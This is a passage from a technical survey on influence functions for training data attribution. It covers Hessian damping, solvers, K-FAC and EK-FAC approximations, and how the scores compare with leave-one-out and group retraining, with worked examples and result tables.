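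The main alternative to damping is a pseudo-inverse. Hong and colleagues used one to compare Hessian approximations because the same λ would distort each matrix differently. The pseudo-inverse multiplies by 1/σ where |σ| exceeds a threshold, 0.0001 in their case, and by zero elsewhere. A direction just above the threshold gets a multiplier of nearly 10,000 and one just below gets zero, whereas damping gives the flattest directions the largest multipliers. Hong and colleagues did not test how sensitive their results were to the threshold. Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by sampling parameters near the trained ones, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that, under a Gaussian approximation, the leading term of the local version is the damped score.

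### Iterative solvers

Iterative solvers compute only the product of the inverse with one vector v, usually the query's gradient. If the damped matrix has only positive eigenvalues, this product is the vector u that minimises

½ uᵀ(H + λI)u − uᵀv,

where I is the identity matrix. The solver approaches this minimum in steps and multiplies the matrix by a vector in each one.

The conjugate gradient method chooses each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, and usually far fewer give a good answer. However, it relies on the matrix staying the same throughout, so every step should use the full dataset. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that it works poorly when each step uses a random batch.

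LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang adopted, works with random batches. It amounts to gradient descent on the expression above, with the Hessian H̃ of a fresh batch in place of H:

u ← u − α[(H̃ + λI)u − v].

Ignoring the randomness and starting from u = 0, the multiplier in a direction of curvature σ after J steps is

[1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ).

The term with the exponent J shrinks to zero as J grows if the step size α is below 1/(σ_max + λ) and σ + λ is positive in every direction. If σ + λ is negative in some direction, the term grows with each step. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) adds damping to its iteration for this reason. Some versions of LiSSA have no step size, and *HyperINF* (2024) points out that convergence then requires all eigenvalues to be at most 1.

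The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest directions then determine how many steps the solver needs. With λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18 (an image classifier), 1,000 for Llama-1 and 2,000 for Mistral (both language models with seven billion parameters). The settings for Llama-1 still leave about 8 per cent of the initial error in directions with no curvature. The recommended number of steps is proportional to 1/λ when λ is small compared with σ_max, so damping of 0.05 would require about a hundred times as many. The method therefore depends on heavy damping to be feasible for models of this size.

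Stopping early has a similar effect to more damping. Wang and colleagues show that the result after J steps is roughly what a fully converged solver would return with damping of

λ + 1/(αJ).

When J is large, this approximation is at most about 23 per cent below the true multiplier. It is very accurate in the steepest directions, but in the flattest ones only if λ is much smaller than 1/(αJ). With α = 0.0005 and J = 1,000, the extra damping, 1/(αJ), is 2. Two researchers who report the same λ may therefore have used different amounts of damping if one ran the solver for longer.

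Random batches can also make the solver diverge when the average matrix would not. Suppose there is one parameter, and one example in a hundred has curvature 100 while the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so α = 0.9 looks safe. But with batches of one example, the solver multiplies its error by −89 whenever it draws the curved example. The error averaged over many runs shrinks, but the typical squared error grows without bound. Klochkov and Liu derived a minimum batch size from the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. It was 100 images for ResNet-18. For Llama-1 it was 50 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), which is usually shorter than a single passage of text.

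LiSSA has modest memory needs, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still counts it as expensive because it often takes thousands of iterations. It also has to start again for each new query. The alternative is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that has an easy inverse. One decomposition then serves all queries, but more computing time can't remove the error that the replacement introduces. (Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterations.)

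### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The first replacement is the Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. A network's loss is a simple function, such as the squared error, applied to the network's outputs. Its Hessian has one part for the curvature of each function:

H = G + R

G = (1/n) Σ Jᵢᵀ Bᵢ Jᵢ

R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ ∇²uₖ(xᵢ, θ).

Here uₖ is the network's k-th output. Jᵢ contains the derivatives of example i's outputs with respect to the parameters, rᵢₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and Bᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the GGN, and it would equal the Hessian if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues and any positive damping makes it invertible.

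In the network with two weights, G is [[w₂², w₁w₂], [w₁w₂, w₁²]] and R is [[0, r], [r, 0]], where r is the prediction minus y. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the fit is perfect, so r = 0 and G equals the Hessian H. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, r is −0.75 and R is larger than G. The direction that had curvature −0.25 in H has curvature 0.5 in G. This gives a stable inverse, but Hong and colleagues caution that R can contain useful information about curvature as well as instability.

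They list three situations in which the loss of R does little harm:

- The network fits every training example almost perfectly, so all the rᵢₖ are near zero. Reaching a minimum isn't enough, because the gradients of different examples can cancel there while the individual rᵢₖ remain large.
- The activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU. The second derivatives of the outputs within a layer then vanish, and R contains only terms that link different layers, as in the example.
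- The network is very wide. Under certain assumptions about its initialisation and learning rate, its outputs stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training.

The first condition is weaker for classifiers than it looks. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss has size 0.01, and the loss's curvature is also small, at 0.0099. A good fit therefore shrinks both R and G, and R need not become small relative to G.

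For squared error and cross-entropy, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix. To compute the Fisher matrix, one draws labels from the model's own predictions, calculates the gradients for those labels, and averages the products of every pair of gradient entries. Using the real labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, prefer the GGN because the empirical Fisher equals the Hessian only under a stricter condition than the GGN does, that the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters. The two matrices differ greatly for the perfectly fitted network with two weights. Its gradient for the real label is zero, so its empirical Fisher is zero, while its GGN is [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

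### One block per layer

The GGN of a large network is as big as its Hessian. The next step keeps only the blocks that belong to a single layer:

G ≈ diag(G₁, …, G_L).

A block-diagonal approximation keeps only each layer's diagonal block of the Hessian, so its inverse consists of the inverses of those blocks. With ten layers of equal size, computing it takes a hundredth of the operations needed to invert the full matrix. For networks with ReLU activations, replacing the Hessian with the GGN adds no further error to this approximation, because their difference R is zero inside the blocks.

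What this step discards are the blocks that couple two layers l and m,

G_lm = (1/n) Σ J_lᵀ B J_m.

These blocks are small if changes in the two layers affect the outputs in unrelated ways. In the network with two weights, the coupling is as large as it can be because both weights scale the same output. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that for linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, the coupling becomes negligible relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have tens of thousands of output classes (one per token), but the proof doesn't cover deep or trained networks.

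Martens and Grosse (2015) analyse the inverse directly in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, the paper that introduced K-FAC. The Fisher matrix is a covariance matrix of gradients, and an off-diagonal entry in the inverse of a covariance matrix is small if one variable adds little to a linear prediction of the other once all the remaining variables are known. The best predictors of a weight's gradient are probably the other gradients in the same layer, followed by those in the neighbouring layers. In a small digit classifier, the block-diagonal matrix approximated the (already factorised) Fisher matrix rather poorly, but its inverse approximated the inverse of the factorised Fisher matrix reasonably well. Influence scores depend on the inverse, so judging the approximation by the entries missing from the matrix can overstate the error in the scores.

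### K-FAC and EK-FAC

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so even its own block has 10¹² entries. K-FAC reduces this by using the form of a layer's gradient. Let hᵢ be the activation that enters the layer at input i, and δⱼ the derivative of the loss with respect to output j, before the activation function. The gradient for the weight between them is the product hᵢδⱼ. An entry of the exact block is therefore an average of four factors, which K-FAC splits in two:

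E[hᵢ hₖ δⱼ δₘ] ≈ E[hᵢ hₖ] · E[δⱼ δₘ].

E stands for the average over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. In matrix form this is

G_l ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A contains the averages for the activations and S those for the derivatives. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces every entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. For the layer above, A and S have only a million entries each, and the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. With damping this last identity fails, so implementations rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors of A and S, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotate back.

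The split is exact if the products of activations are statistically independent of the products of derivatives. Martens and Grosse call it a "major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. Suppose a weight's activation is 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and the derivative is ±2 on half and 0 on the rest. K-FAC gives a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. The true curvature is 8 if the activation and the derivative are non-zero on the same examples, and 0 if they are non-zero on different examples.

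Martens and Grosse express the error in terms of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure dependence beyond pairwise correlation. The error is zero if the activations and derivatives have a joint Gaussian distribution. In the middle layers of their digit classifier, the errors added up to 2,894, and the upper bound from the cumulants was 4,135, a fairly good prediction of their size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention two cases where the approximation is exact. In a dataset with a single example, the activations are constant, and in a deep network without nonlinearities trained on squared error, the averages for the derivatives are the same for every input. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, require two further assumptions about how activations and derivatives vary across positions.

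EK-FAC lies between the exact block and K-FAC. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, the columns of a matrix U, but measures the curvature along each of them:

G_l ≈ U D Uᵀ, with D_kk = E[(Uᵀ∇_l)ₖ²].

Here ∇_l is the layer's gradient, again with labels drawn from the model. K-FAC instead takes each curvature to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* that setting D to the measured curvatures minimizes the approximation's total squared error over all entries of G_l. In the coordinates given by U, this choice makes the diagonal part of the error zero. The off-diagonal part doesn't depend on D, so no choice of D can correct for columns of U that aren't eigenvectors of G_l.

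Here is a layer in which they do. It has two inputs and one output, and three kinds of examples make up almost all of the training data in equal numbers:

| Activations | Average squared derivative |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.85 |
| (1, −1) | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |

The exact block is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. A is diagonal with entries 1 and 2/3, and S is 1, so K-FAC's approximation equals A. EK-FAC corrects the 2/3 to 1, the true curvature along that axis. But the exact block's curvature is highest along (1, 1), at 1.9, and lowest along (1, −1), at 0.1. Neither approximation captures this difference, because the two inputs are uncorrelated in the activations alone. The correlation of 0.9 arises only when large derivatives coincide with activations of the same sign.

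George and colleagues warn that a more accurate approximation of a matrix doesn't guarantee a more accurate result when its inverse is multiplied by a gradient. In this layer, multiplying the gradient (0, 1) by the exact inverse gives (−4.74, 5.26), while EK-FAC gives (0, 1) and K-FAC gives (0, 1.5). K-FAC's result is closer to the exact one than EK-FAC's, even though its matrix is further from the exact block.

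### Errors in the matrix, the ranking and the scores

Let H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] be the Hessian of a whole model with two parameters, and let the query gradient be (1, 0). Three training examples have gradients a = (1, 0), b = (0, −1) and c = (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the product of the query gradient, the inverse matrix and the training gradient, which is the influence score without the factor 1/n.

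| Matrix used | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact H | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.26 | a, b, c |
| H with damping of 0.1 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | a, b, c |
| H with damping of 2 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.13 | a, c, b |
| Ten solver steps, α = 0.5, no damping | 2.27 | 1.74 | 0.26 | a, b, c |
| Diagonal of H only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | a, c, b |

A block-diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian if the two parameters belong to different layers. Example b's score then falls to zero, because its gradient is perpendicular to the query's and affects the query only through the coupling between the parameters. With the coupling included, b is almost as influential as a. Example c has a larger dot product with the query, but its gradient lies entirely in the steep direction, where changing the parameters sharply raises the loss on the other training data.

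Damping of 0.1 roughly halves the scores of a and b, since it doubles the curvature of the flat direction from 0.1 to 0.2, and hardly changes the score of c. The ranking stays the same at this damping, but b and c change places once λ exceeds 1.7. A rule that counts every score above 3 as influential selects two examples with the exact matrix and none with the damped one, so the meaning of such a threshold depends on the damping.

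The solver also recovers the order of the scores sooner than their sizes. It ranks the examples correctly after three steps, but the score of *a* is still less than half its final value after ten steps and takes about a hundred to come within 1 per cent of it.

The size of the error in the matrix predicts neither of these outcomes. Doubling every entry of H is a large error, but it halves all the scores and so preserves their order. Raising the two entries of 0.9 to 0.99 changes the matrix slightly less than damping of 0.1 does. It keeps the ranking a, b, c but raises the scores of a and b to about 50, because the curvature of the flat direction falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

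## Retraining neural networks without a single example

The most direct test of an influence score is to compare it with the leave-one-out effect. The comparison tests everything at once, including the approximate Hessian, the damping and the assumption that training has reached a minimum, so a mismatch doesn't show which part failed. A mismatch may not even mean the estimate is wrong, because researchers retrain neural networks in several ways that give different results.

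### Early comparisons

Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They picked one misclassified test image and removed the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They then trained a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation (which compares values instead of ranks) of 0.86.

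This network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Koh and Liang started each retraining run from the trained parameters rather than from scratch, and continued for 30,000 steps without the image in question. The results therefore mix the effect of removing the image with the effect of more training. Their appendix partly defends this by arguing that, for a single Newton step near a minimum, the extra training adds about the same shift whichever image is missing, and a common shift doesn't change a correlation.

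Kinks in the loss caused a separate problem. The hinge loss of a support vector machine consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the kink. As a result, the influence estimates were considerably too large. When Koh and Liang computed them with a slightly rounded version of the loss, their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.95.

### Depth, width, weight decay and the choice of query

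Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result for the small convolutional network holds for other networks. They started with small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. These networks were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, so approximating it can't explain the drops.

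They then moved to larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and removed each of the 40 most influential training images, one at a time. They again started retraining from the trained parameters, and ran it for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the networks.

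| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
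| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The correlations are generally lower for the deeper networks and for the queries with median loss. Weight decay has no consistent effect, since VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10. With 40 examples, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so ResNet50's 0.22 on MNIST could be due to chance. Many differences between neighbouring entries are also too small to interpret.

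Even for the small convolutional network, the rank correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the query. The correlation dropped further for images around the 30th percentile of scores. Scores in that range differ so little that a small error in the estimate or the retraining can change their order.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two queries were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that the retraining results were reliable, so they continued training for the same two epochs (passes through the data) with no image removed. One query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. The same shift in every run would not change the ranking, but the retraining results varied a lot. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images to get a reliable measurement at this scale.

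### Objections to the retraining experiments

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the disagreement to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier work. But they retrained only the top layer and computed the scores only for its parameters, which may also have hidden an effect. With the other layers fixed, fitting the top layer is a convex problem no matter how deep the network is.

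The correlations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were indeed low. With ten repeats per network, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the results worsened sharply as the number of parameters grew. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the low correlations mean.

Epifano and colleagues object to two parts of the usual test. The first is rank correlation, which was about 0.85 in magnitude both for an Iris network whose estimates followed the true changes up to scale and for an MNIST network whose estimates were often far off. The second is retraining from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. When they did this, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations with both ways of retraining, but Epifano and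 colleagues argue that nobody has shown the shortcut to be valid for large datasets.

They conclude that a flawed test provides no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. It provides no evidence that they are accurate either.

### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues measured the possible causes separately in their 2022 paper. They started from ordinary leave-one-out retraining and changed the procedure in five steps until it became the influence calculation:

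1. Warm start. Retraining begins at the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. Proximity. A penalty discourages moving away from the trained parameters, as damping does.
3. Non-convergence. A new objective makes the trained parameters optimal even if training stopped early.
4. Linearisation. Straight-line and quadratic approximations replace the network's outputs and loss.
5. Solver error. An iterative solver such as LiSSA gives an approximate answer to the resulting linear problem.

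The starting point for retraining matters when several sets of parameters fit the data equally well. Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained by gradient descent from (0, 0). Example A has inputs (1, 1), example B has inputs (1, 0), and both have the label 2. The only perfect fit is w = (2, 0). Without B, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, and gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1). Retraining from scratch without B therefore lowers the prediction for a query with inputs (1, 0) from 2 to 1. A warm start from (2, 0) changes nothing, because those weights already fit A. The influence score is also zero, because the gradient of the loss on B is zero at (2, 0), so it misses the entire effect of retraining from scratch.

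For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured how far each of the five steps changed the network's outputs on the training data. All five differences were small for logistic regression. In the neural networks, which included image classifiers, an autoencoder and a two-layer language model, the first three were larger than the last two, usually by at least a factor of ten. For the language model, non-convergence made the largest difference; the researchers had trained that model for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

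In further tests on an MNIST network, more weight decay reduced all five differences, and wider layers reduced the linearisation error, whereas depth had no strong effect. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Damping can therefore make the calculation more accurate while moving the result it estimates further from that of ordinary retraining.

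### The proximal Bregman response function

The procedure after the first three steps is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above the tangent to the loss at the old ones:

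Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(uₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uₛ)ᵀ(u − uₛ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss as a function of the outputs, and u and uₛ are the outputs for example i under θ and θₛ. If the loss is half the squared error, Dᵢ is ½(u − uₛ)², which amounts to training on the network's own current predictions instead of the labels. The second term of the PBRF pushes the network to fit z worse. The third keeps the parameters near θₛ.

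The ten incomes from the first section show what this changes. Their mean is 40,000, but suppose training stops early at 35,000. The table compares three ways of estimating the change from 35,000 when one person leaves, with no damping:

| Income removed | Continued training to convergence | PBRF | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | −5,000 | −10,556 | −9,500 |
| 30,000 | +6,111 | +556 | +500 |

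Continued training would raise the estimate by 5,000 even if nobody left, and both entries in the first column include this shift. The PBRF excludes it because 35,000 is already optimal for its first term. The influence score differs from the PBRF only because of linearisation, which here makes the score a tenth too small.

For MNIST classifiers, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the change in test loss under each procedure. These are the rank correlations:

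| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples per network, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction, but the PBRF's advantage is much too large to be due to chance. The examples were chosen at random, whereas Basu and colleagues removed the most influential ones, whose effects are easier to detect. This may explain some of the higher correlations in their study.

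Agreement with the PBRF is strong evidence that the influence calculation computes what its local formula is meant to compute, but it isn't independent evidence that the scores are useful, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF to share the formula's starting point and damping. The PBRF measures how the result for a query would change if someone adjusted this particular network to fit z worse while largely preserving its other behaviour. That may be the right measure for studying one existing network or finding mislabelled examples. To know whether a newly trained network would make the same prediction without z, one needs the effect of retraining from scratch, which the scores in this experiment did not predict.

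### Retraining noise

Because of retraining noise, even retraining from scratch doesn't give one definite answer. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this noise in a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They computed the leave-one-out effect of every training image on each of 200 test images, then repeated this with a different random initialisation. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.04. Changing the order of the data instead gave 0.05, and changing the batch size gave 0.12.

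Influence scores were no more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.01 between initialisations. The most influential tenth of the images overlapped by 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for leave-one-out effects and 10 per cent expected by chance.

A simple model shows what such a low correlation implies. Suppose each measured effect is the sum of a part that is the same in every run, with variance a across examples, and a part that changes from run to run, with variance b. The correlation between two independent sets of measurements is then

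a / (a + b).

If this is 0.04, b is 24 times a, so most of what one retraining measures would not recur in the next. Even a perfect estimate of the consistent part would correlate at only √0.04 = 0.2 with a single set of retrainings. Averaging R runs for each example divides b by R, so raising this maximum correlation to 0.9 would take about 100 runs per example, or 100,000 trained networks for a dataset of 1,000 images.

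The problem usually gets worse as datasets grow, because the effect of one example shrinks roughly as 1/n while the differences between runs need not shrink. It is much smaller for models that train to nearly the same result each time. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) compares two sets of leave-one-out retrainings for Cox regression, a statistical model of survival times, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.997. The paper treats this correlation as a reference upper limit for an estimate's correlation with retraining. In the simple model above, a noise-free estimate could exceed that limit and reach its square root.

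K and Søgaard proposed averaging influence scores over several trained networks and found that the averages were much more stable. But a stable score isn't necessarily accurate. Plain dot products and cosine similarities between gradients were among the most stable scores in their study, but among the worst at detecting examples an attacker had planted in the training data.

### A distribution of trained models

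*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing a training example changes this distribution. The example's distributional influence is defined as the difference between the distributions of the model's output on the query with and without that example in the training set.

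The difference in means is one possible measure, but it can miss a large change. Suppose that with a training example, half of all training runs give the query a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, while without it every run gives 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both cases. Removing the example reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.4.

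Even when two runs use the same random seed, removing an example from a dataset with a fixed batch size changes when the later examples appear, and small differences can grow during training until the network ends up at a different minimum. A local estimate can't predict such a jump in a particular run. It may still describe the distribution over all runs fairly well, for instance if runs that leave a region are replaced by similar ones that enter it.

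Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues also give a reason for using influence functions without convexity. They differentiate the final parameters with respect to an example's weight, through every step of a training run. If the run settles at a local minimum and certain conditions hold, this derivative converges to the influence function, plus a part in the flat directions of the loss that depends on the path training took. Shifting each trained model by its influence estimate therefore gives an approximate sample of the models retrained without the example.

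The theorem's conditions include a learning rate that shrinks towards zero and non-zero curvatures that all stay above some fixed positive value. Real networks often stop training earlier and have many directions of very small curvature, so the theorem doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are in practice.

### Following the training path

For a network far from a minimum, one can use unrolled differentiation, which keeps the derivative along the training path instead of replacing it with its limit. Leaving example z out of one training step shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step with learning rate η multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the current batch. Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest network to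 which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. In a segment of K steps, the effects of leaving z out add up to a multiplier of

[1 − exp(−ηKσ)] / σ

in a direction of curvature σ. This has almost the same form as LiSSA's multiplier after a limited number of steps, so short training acts like damping of 1/(ηK). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, a direction of curvature 0.001 gets a multiplier of about 10, whereas the undamped inverse Hessian would give it 1,000. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function whose damping comes from the length of training.

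Dividing training into several segments also shows when an example mattered. Each later segment multiplies the shift from an earlier one by exp(−ηKσ) in a direction of curvature σ. With the same η and K, one later segment leaves less than 0.01 per cent of the shift in a direction of curvature 1, but 90 per cent in a direction of curvature 0.01. An early example's effect therefore lasts longer in flatter directions. An ordinary influence function can't represent this effect of timing because it uses only the final parameters.

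Bae, Lin and colleagues used six saved copies of the network, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods on most tasks. Its advantage was clearest for networks trained for only three epochs and for networks trained on two datasets in succession. In these comparisons, the researchers removed half the data at a time. When they removed a single example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method, including SOURCE. They attribute the drop to noise from retraining, which makes such a small effect hard to measure.

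### Errors of trajectory-based attribution

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, avoided most of the retraining noise by measuring the effect of removing an example from only a single training step. They removed it there and replayed the rest of the run with the recorded batches and learning rates. The remaining randomness, such as rounding differences on graphics processors, was small compared with the errors of the estimates.

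They found that the main avoidable error came from the optimiser. Earlier methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern networks use AdamW, which averages gradients over time and scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Leaving out an example changes these running averages and therefore affects later updates too. The researchers derived a version of the estimate that follows AdamW's actual updates. The table gives rank correlations with the replayed runs at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested for each network:

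| Network | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
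| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B are language models, the latter with about a billion parameters. The correction helped in every setting, but for the convolutional network at the high learning rate, the correlation rose sixfold to only 0.09.

In an analysis of the fully connected network, nearly all the remaining error came from the linear approximation of the parameter change. A larger learning rate increases the error at each step, and more error accumulates when more training steps remain. Near the end of training, the corrected estimate ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the two MNIST networks.

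These correlations are not directly comparable with those for ordinary leave-one-out retraining, which removes an example from every epoch. The replayed runs remove only one appearance of the example and keep everything else about the original run fixed, so they measure what one update contributed to one particular model.

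## Retraining without whole groups

Removing one example often changes a network less than retraining noise does. Removing hundreds together has a larger effect that is easier to measure, and it is closer to what people usually want to know, such as how much a model depends on one hospital's patients or one annotator's labels. But it requires extrapolating the linear estimate much further.

### Logistic regression on five datasets

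Koh and colleagues tried to make the influence estimate as inaccurate as they could. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and chose coherent groups whose removal would change the model a lot.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
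| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text links a chemical to a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

They formed the groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- examples from one cluster of similar inputs
- examples from one cluster of similar gradients
- random examples from one class
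- random examples from the whole training set
- examples with large positive influence on a query's loss
- examples with large negative influence on a query's loss

Each of the first five methods produced 100 groups, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training set. The last two produced 100 such groups for each of six queries, three chosen at random and the three with the highest loss. That makes 1,700 groups per dataset, or slightly fewer for MNIST, whose classes are too small for the largest single-class groups. Koh and colleagues retrained the model once without each group.

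The rank correlation between additive estimates and group effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, for the prediction on a query, its loss and the self-loss. However, the estimates often differed greatly in size from the actual effects. Most were too small, as expected, because removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature. The exception was groups whose removal lowered a query's loss, where the curvature of the loss has the opposite effect. Results were similar for queries with a typical loss, and stronger penalties raised the correlations.

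These correlations combine groups whose sizes differ by a factor of a hundred. A larger group tends to have both a larger estimate and a larger effect, so part of the agreement may come from size alone. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem for the high-influence groups by drawing each at random from a larger pool. The smallest of these groups, for instance, could contain one in fifteen of the examples in the top 3.75 per cent. This gave them small groups with both high and moderate average influence, but they rarely removed the very top of a ranking as a result.

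### Rankings without magnitudes

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.62 probability of readmission, and the hospital flags every patient above 0.5. The training data come from three clinics, and the estimates rank their effects correctly but are too small:

| Clinic removed | Estimated change | Actual change | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.49 |
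| C | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.32 |

The hospital can use the ranking to decide which clinic's records to inspect first, or which clinic to leave out if there is time for only one retraining run. It can't use the estimates to decide whether the flag depends on any single clinic. According to the estimates, the flag would remain whichever clinic was removed, but removing either B or C would actually clear the patient. The hospital also can't divide credit or blame in proportion to the estimates, because clinic C accounts for 43 per cent of the estimated total and 61 per cent of the actual changes.

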